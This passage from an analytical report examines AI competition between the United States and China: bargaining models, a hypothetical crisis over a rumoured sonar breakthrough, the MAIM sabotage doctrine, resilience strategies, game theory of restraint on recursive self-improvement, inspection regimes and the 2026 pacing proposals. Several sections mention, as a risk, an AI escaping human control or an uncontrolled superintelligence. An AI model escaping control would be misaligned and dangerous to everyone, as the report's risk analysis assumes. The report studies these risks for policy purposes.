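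p₁ + p₂ > 1 + c₁ + c₂

If both sides think the odds are even and expect to lose 0.1 of the disputed value by fighting, each will settle for 0.4, which leaves 0.2 to bargain over. But suppose one side has secretly broken into the other's air-defence network and puts its own chance of winning at 0.7, while the other, unaware of this, puts its own chance at 0.6. They will want at least 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to more than there is to divide. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack has already compromised it.

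The first side could reveal what it has done, but its rival would then repair the network. The rival might also suspect a bluff, since weak states have good reason to boast, as Khrushchev did. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, identify three reasons a state might still reveal a secret capability: to avoid having to use force, to make a confrontation less risky, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

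Between nuclear powers, confidence about a conventional battle should not be enough to cause a war. If the two sides' costs add up to 1 or more, no pair of estimates can satisfy the inequality. The danger returns if one side privately believes its AI can prevent retaliation, because it then expects to lose much less in a war. A state might also fight because it expects its rival to back down before using nuclear weapons.

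### Pressure to launch faster

Fear of a disarming strike can be dangerous even if nobody is planning one. Rendall and colleagues warn that this fear could make states "quick on the trigger" in a crisis.

A frightened government could launch on warning, let more officers order a launch, or hand part of the decision to machines. In 2022 North Korea announced that a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. The United States and China have both promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but a president could let a submarine captain decide whether to launch without breaking that promise. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

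The Modern War Institute essay points out that uncertainty can also discourage a first strike, because an attacker who doubts its information has reason to wait. But a defender may raise its alert level over a 5 per cent chance of disaster. Uncertainty therefore probably makes a planned first strike less likely and an accidental war more likely.

### A crisis over a rumour

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that rivals may act on rumours of a breakthrough long before any AI system can do what they fear. In a hypothetical crisis, an American laboratory's unreleased model has found a new way to detect submarines in old sonar recordings. The method fails at sea, but only the laboratory and the US Navy know this.

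1. On Monday a news site reports that American AI can find Chinese missile submarines. Washington declines to comment, as it always does on such matters.
2. By Wednesday Chinese analysts have confirmed that the laboratory's data centre is running at full power, which it would be in any case. They put the chance that the report is true at 20 per cent.
3. On Thursday, to protect its forces, China sends extra submarines to sea and moves its mobile missiles out of their bases.
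4. American satellites see the missiles move. Officials in Washington know that they have no new weapon, so they do not think of fear as an explanation. They suspect that China is preparing to attack Taiwan, put bombers on alert and order attack submarines to follow the Chinese ones.
5. On Saturday China discovers that the Americans are following its submarines. They are using ordinary methods and picked up the submarines as they left port, but China thinks such close tracking is three times as likely if the report is true. Its estimate rises from 20 to 43 per cent.
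6. China prepares to launch its missiles on warning of an attack. The United States detects the preparations and shortens its own procedures.

Neither country has gained a usable weapon, but by Sunday a faulty sensor on either side would be far more dangerous than a week earlier. China mistakes the American response to China's own alert for evidence of a breakthrough. Garthoff finds a similar error among Cold War intelligence analysts, who hardly ever considered that Soviet forces might be a reaction to American ones.

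Washington could try to stop this by explaining that the method had failed, but to be convincing it would have to reveal something about its sonar, and China might still not believe it. A private message on Thursday, before the American alert, would have had a better chance. Humans make every decision in this example. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns in Kreps and colleagues' collection of a "flash war", in which automated systems react to one another and do serious harm before anyone can intervene.

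### Would faster progress be safer?

In the same collection, Sarah Kreps uses the early Cold War to support her case for a faster race. From 1945 to 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that a quicker transition to AGI would shorten the period of uncertainty. AGI might then help governments foresee how a rival would interpret their actions, and so avoid some misunderstandings.

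Brundage draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War. The superpowers took many years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction, hold talks between their armed forces and agree on ways to build confidence. They set up a hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how badly they needed one. AI could change the situation within weeks or months, which would leave no time for such learning. Competition also tempts companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security.

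The disagreement is partly about whether a short, intense danger is worse than a long, mild one. If a slow transition lasts 20 years with a 3 per cent risk of war each year, the total risk is about 46 per cent. A two-year transition would be worse only if its risk were above 26 per cent a year. Nobody knows the real figures, and the slow transition's total risk would be lower if states used the time to reduce the yearly risk.

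Kreps's case depends on openness as well as speed. She assumes that the main governments and companies can follow one another's progress through published tests, computing use and disclosures about models. She accepts that a state might refuse to be open, since it could put itself at a disadvantage if its rival keeps secrets. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) supports the value of openness. In its mathematical model, uncertainty about a rival pushes a developer to deploy AGI early, but if reliable monitoring shows that the rival is far behind, the leader can put safety first. Monitoring would presumably reassure the leader less if it showed the rival close behind.

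A fast race may also be a secretive one. The collection's editors think much depends on whether competition makes transparency less likely, and companies have so far withheld some of their strongest models. If self-improvement has no visible threshold, states may remain uncertain about their rivals' progress even after AGI arrives.

Clearer knowledge of a rival's strength does not always bring calm either. The Cuban missile crisis came a year after American satellites had disproved the missile gap. One common explanation is that Khrushchev, who could no longer pretend that the Soviet Union was ahead, put missiles in Cuba partly to make up for how far behind it was.

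## Sabotage threats, resilience and agreed limits

A government afraid of a rival's AI project could threaten to sabotage it instead of going to war. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They think states will behave this way by default, and that with some preparation the result could be fairly stable.

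The sabotage could start small. Delaney lists what China might do to an American project, from the mildest step to the most extreme:

1. Cyberattacks on training runs and data centres.
2. Sabotage that is hard to trace, such as hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables.
3. Repeated assassinations of leading AI researchers.
4. Missile strikes on data centres and the power grid.
5. Tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure.
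6. Nuclear explosions high above the United States, to destroy electronics across the country.

He thinks China would be much less likely to take the later steps. It would probably begin with cyberattacks, which would show the United States how seriously China took the matter and leave time to negotiate.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that, under MAIM, governments should tell rivals what they would sabotage, above all AI research that runs without any human involvement. It also calls on them to keep discussing where the limits lie, accept inspections, and avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests putting data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people. MAIM would only have to last some years, until states could replace it with limits they can verify.

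### Objections to the threat

MAIM's best-known critics are three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, who wrote *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Mazarr later restated their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The first is that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. The second is that neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, especially as there is no obvious threshold for acting. The third is that the two countries would watch each other with something close to paranoia, in what the critics call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

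Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an attacker has easier options than bombing everything. The largest data centres are hard to hide, most AI companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. An attack would not have to destroy every chip either, because in the simplest version of the growth equation, destroying half would make every later advance take twice as long.

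They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everybody would notice a national power cut, but a company could hand its research over to AI without any foreign government knowing.

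The critics' best argument is that the threat of sabotage may not deter a state from pursuing its AI project, because the state also loses the project if it gives it up. Suppose success would be worth 10 to a state, and sabotage has a 90 per cent chance of stopping it. If the state would lose nothing but the project, it races, because racing is worth 1 on average and giving up is worth 0. The threat works only if successful sabotage would also cause further losses of more than about 1.1, such as wasted investment or damage to the power grid. But the more damage an attack does beyond the AI project, the more likely it is to start a war.

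Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could help even if it does not stop a determined state. The state would have to spend money protecting its data centres, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They add that the danger of misjudging a rival comes from the race itself, since frightened governments would consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM. This argument is fair when applied to the first cyberattack, but less persuasive for a public doctrine that commits a government to further steps if the first one fails, because backing down then becomes embarrassing.

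### How likely is it to slow AI?

Delaney breaks the argument into three premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
- China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

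Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. The same numbers also imply the chances of the other outcomes:

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects to, but does not delay American AI by six months | 28% |
| China delays American AI, and the United States backs down | 25% |
| China delays American AI, and the United States does not back down | 17% |

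The 25 per cent is Delaney's estimate of the chance that the threats and attacks will slow AI by six months or more. The chance of peace is a separate figure, since the delay could come from missile strikes, and peace could also hold in the first two rows because nobody attacks. The 17 per cent is not the chance of a world war, because the United States might move its AI research underground instead. These are one analyst's judgements, and the premises affect one another. For example, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back, and the United States may not race at all if it expects China to attack.

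A six-month delay would be large compared with the American lead, which has averaged about seven months. It would also give researchers time to make AI safer. Delaney notes that whether the delay is worth the risk depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve the safety problem with the extra time, and how people feel about sharing the future with China.

### Making states harder to hurt

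In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a different strategy, in which states prepare to survive the arrival of advanced AI without trying to control when it comes. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to get better at countering new AI-enabled weapons quickly. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the AI race turns out, rather than to win the race or slow it, and it borrows from the measures that calmed the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

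In Mazarr's version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would also formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would gather as much intelligence as possible about the other and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Most important, each would hide, disperse and defend its data centres, keep spare capacity, and prepare its hospitals, power grid and population to cope with attacks and accidents.

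He objects that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. The superpowers were safe because neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires each side to stay ready to strike first. But protecting a data centre differs somewhat from hiding a submarine, which lets its owner retaliate and does little to stop the other side from retaliating too. A data centre that nobody can sabotage might produce the weapon its owner's rival fears, so protecting it could frighten the rival more. Dispersed and hidden data centres are also harder to inspect.

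Mazarr is less worried by this because he does not expect a sudden leap. He thinks superintelligence will emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", earlier in some fields than in others, and that many of its advantages will take years to have practical effects. No single step would then let one state dominate the rest or make an attack look necessary. This fits the theory of preventive war, in which the same loss of power is much less dangerous when spread over several years.

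If he is wrong about the pace, his strategy is much weaker, because a promise not to attack is hard to keep when a rival seems months away from finding every missile submarine. He acknowledges that leaders who expected a sudden shift might be tempted to attack, though he sees little sign that American or Chinese officials expect one. Some resilience would be useful either way, since a country with well-protected hospitals and power stations loses less in a cyberattack, whoever is ahead in AI. Another RAND paper argues that even modest advantages in resilience could help a country that is beaten to advanced AI pull ahead later.

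### When mutual restraint is stable

States could avoid much of the danger if they all agreed not to start a self-improvement loop. Whether such an agreement could last depends on what each side would gain by breaking it.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Conitzer (2026) imagines two players who each decide whether to start RSI. A player who starts gains a benefit of 1 but also creates a risk for everybody, such as an AI that escapes human control. The expected damage to each player is d. (Conitzer writes r, which has another meaning in this report.) If both start, the expected damage might double, if each attempt is a separate chance for something to go wrong, or stay the same, if RSI is either safe or disastrous whoever does it.

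The table shows what one player gets in three versions of the game.

| What happens | d = 0.75, damage doubles if both start | d = 1.5, damage doubles if both start | d = 1.5, damage stays the same if both start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | −0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Only this player starts | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Only the other player starts | −0.75 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
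| Is mutual restraint stable? | No | Yes | Only with enough trust |

In the first version, each player does better by starting, whatever the other does. Both therefore start and get −0.5, although they would each get 0 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise to hold back is worthless without a penalty for breaking it. In the second version, starting is a mistake even for a player acting alone.

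The third version is the most interesting. If the other player holds back, holding back is better (0 against −0.5). If the other player starts, the danger exists anyway and it is better to get the benefit too (−0.5 against −1.5). Let q be the chance that the other player will hold back. Holding back then gives −(1 − q)d on average, and starting gives 1 − d. Holding back is better when:

q > 1/d

A player needs to be more than 67 per cent sure of the other's restraint when d is 1.5, but only 25 per cent sure when d is 4. Conitzer thinks reality is somewhere between his two assumptions about damage. If d is 1.5 and a second start adds half as much damage as the first, the required confidence falls to 33 per cent.

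*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the race to superintelligence resembles this third version, which it calls a *trust dilemma*. Racing could bring war, a superintelligence that nobody controls, or a coup by the few people who control one, so both states would rather hold back if each could trust the other to do the same. A study described in a RAND newsletter concludes, less hopefully, that the race could turn out to be a prisoner's dilemma.

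The disagreement is easier to understand if the game includes a military lead, which Conitzer's version leaves out. Suppose a player who starts alone gains an extra w, and the player left behind loses w. The condition for holding back becomes:

q > (1 + w)/d

With d at 4 and w at 1, the required confidence rises from 25 to 50 per cent. If w is 3 or more, no amount of confidence is enough, because starting alone is at least as good as mutual restraint and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* assumes a decisive military advantage, which makes w very large, so its argument works only if the dangers of racing are even larger. A government will see a trust dilemma if it fears losing control of its AI, but may think the advantage is worth racing for if it is confident of keeping control.

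Conitzer argues that habit leads players to race even in a game where both prefer not to. Companies have always pushed ahead with weaker AI, so everyone expects everyone else to do the same with RSI.

States and companies can also change course as they watch each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. The risk of disaster begins when AI gets ahead of safety. If that risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, they slow down voluntarily, because a disaster would end both firms' profits. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can persist, and much depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes slowing down easier to sustain.

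Secrecy makes agreed limits harder to sustain, since a firm can build a lead before its competitor can respond. If AI were advancing at ten times its old pace, a firm that hid its models for four months could gain more than three years of progress at the old pace. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think their results might apply to the United States and China.

### Promises from the leading state

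The United States could instead keep developing AI and promise not to use it to threaten other countries' survival. Patell and Guest examine ways to make this promise believable. A president could make it publicly, so that breaking it would damage the country's reputation. Developers could also train American models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. Delaney adds that the models would then have to block any attempt to build a new AI without this safeguard, a restriction the United States might be unwilling to accept.

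Patell and Guest identify two problems. The first is an extreme commitment problem, because a country that can dictate terms to everybody has little reason to protect its reputation. An aggressive government could make the same promise as a peaceful one, then break it once it was strong enough. The second is that governments change. A rival may trust the president who makes the promise but not the next one, or may think overwhelming power would change anyone's intentions.

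The promise does not have to be fully convincing, though. A rival would fear for its survival only if it thought that a decisive advantage was possible, that the United States was about to get one, and that the United States would use it. Suppose the rival puts these chances at 80, 60 and 60 per cent, which makes the overall chance 29 per cent. That is above the 22 per cent that justified an attack in the earlier example. If American promises lower the last figure to 40 per cent and the others stay the same, the overall chance falls to 19 per cent and waiting becomes the better choice. If the rival expects to catch up within a few years, the promise needs to hold only until then.

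### What inspectors could check

An agreement not to race lets each side check whether the other is complying before the balance of power shifts. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. If inspections reduced the 20 per cent to 5, holding back would become the safer choice.

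The inspections would not have to be perfect. Suppose a state is 50 per cent sure that its rival is complying but needs to be 67 per cent sure. The inspectors would catch a cheat 60 per cent of the time and would never accuse an honest state. If they find nothing, the state can be 71 per cent sure that its rival is complying.

A harder problem is that inspectors may learn too much. *The Manhattan Trap* cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that this is why arms control is rare. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it helps an enemy plan an attack. An inspector checking that a military data centre is not training a forbidden model might find out which weapons the centre helps to run.

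Arms control tends to work best when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and the economy does not depend on it. AI in general meets neither condition. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need unusually large data centres and nobody would yet depend on its product. This was more plausible when the paper appeared in December 2024 than it is now. AI companies use the models they already sell to research successor models, and often do this research on the same kind of chips that serve their customers.

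Inspectors could therefore check some parts of an agreement much more easily than others:

| Possible limit | How to check it | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Satellites, purchase records, devices that report a chip's location | Smuggled chips, many small sites |
| Size of training runs | Inspections, monitoring built into chips | Splitting a run across sites, or labelling it as something else |
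| How much research AI does | Staff interviews, whistleblowers, inspectors inside the company | Secret teams, false records |
| New algorithms | Whistleblowers and spies | Keeping the idea among a few people |

Limits on chips are the easiest to check, but a software-driven intelligence explosion needs no new chips. Limiting it directly would require inspectors to know what happens inside the laboratories, where both governments and companies have the most to hide. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* includes arguments that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AGI, and proposes alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

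States would also have to agree on when, if ever, the limits should end. At an AI safety meeting in October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions for going ahead with RSI. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that the participants had very different ideas of what RSI would lead to.

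### The pacing proposals of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress would "still seem fast". Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed a letter urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown.

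On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its *alignment*, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff away from making its models more capable.

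Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", explaining that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks is half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, but only an eighth to a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months over Chinese models.

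The delay will probably slow the world's progress by much less than six weeks, because it affects one training run at one company and its competitors can carry on. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project's response to Amodei, calls the plan a step in the right direction but says that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States is not years ahead of China, so it would probably need an agreement with China to slow down for that long.

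Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China, partly because a pause would show China that it is serious. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they had to. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. In the terms of Conitzer's game, Lifland hopes that holding back first will raise each side's trust in the other, while Amodei gives more weight to what happens if only one side holds back. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project had already proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, with more openness from AI companies and power spread across more companies and countries.

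Amodei's second essay also proposes principles for legislation, which include outside evaluators with the same access as employees and a speed limit to prevent full RSI (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Unlike satellites, such evaluators could see how much of the research was being done by AI. But a foreign government would have to trust evaluators chosen by an American company, or be allowed to send its own.

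There is some tension between Anthropic's delay and MAIM. Better protection for model weights makes it harder for China to catch up by theft, and probably also harder to reach the systems it would need to sabotage. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM might not want AI companies to have the strongest possible security, since states that cannot disrupt a project with cyberattacks may turn to missiles. But weak security would also let in criminals and terrorists, who have no interest in a stable balance.

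Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI wants to pace AI development too. A speed limit would need a measure of capability that all sides accepted. Pretraining loss is a single number that would be simple to write into an agreement, but it misses gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, although o3 was far more capable. Two countries could therefore both respect a limit on loss while one gained a large advantage.

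All of these are proposals or decisions by companies and researchers, so none of them commits the United States or China to slow down.
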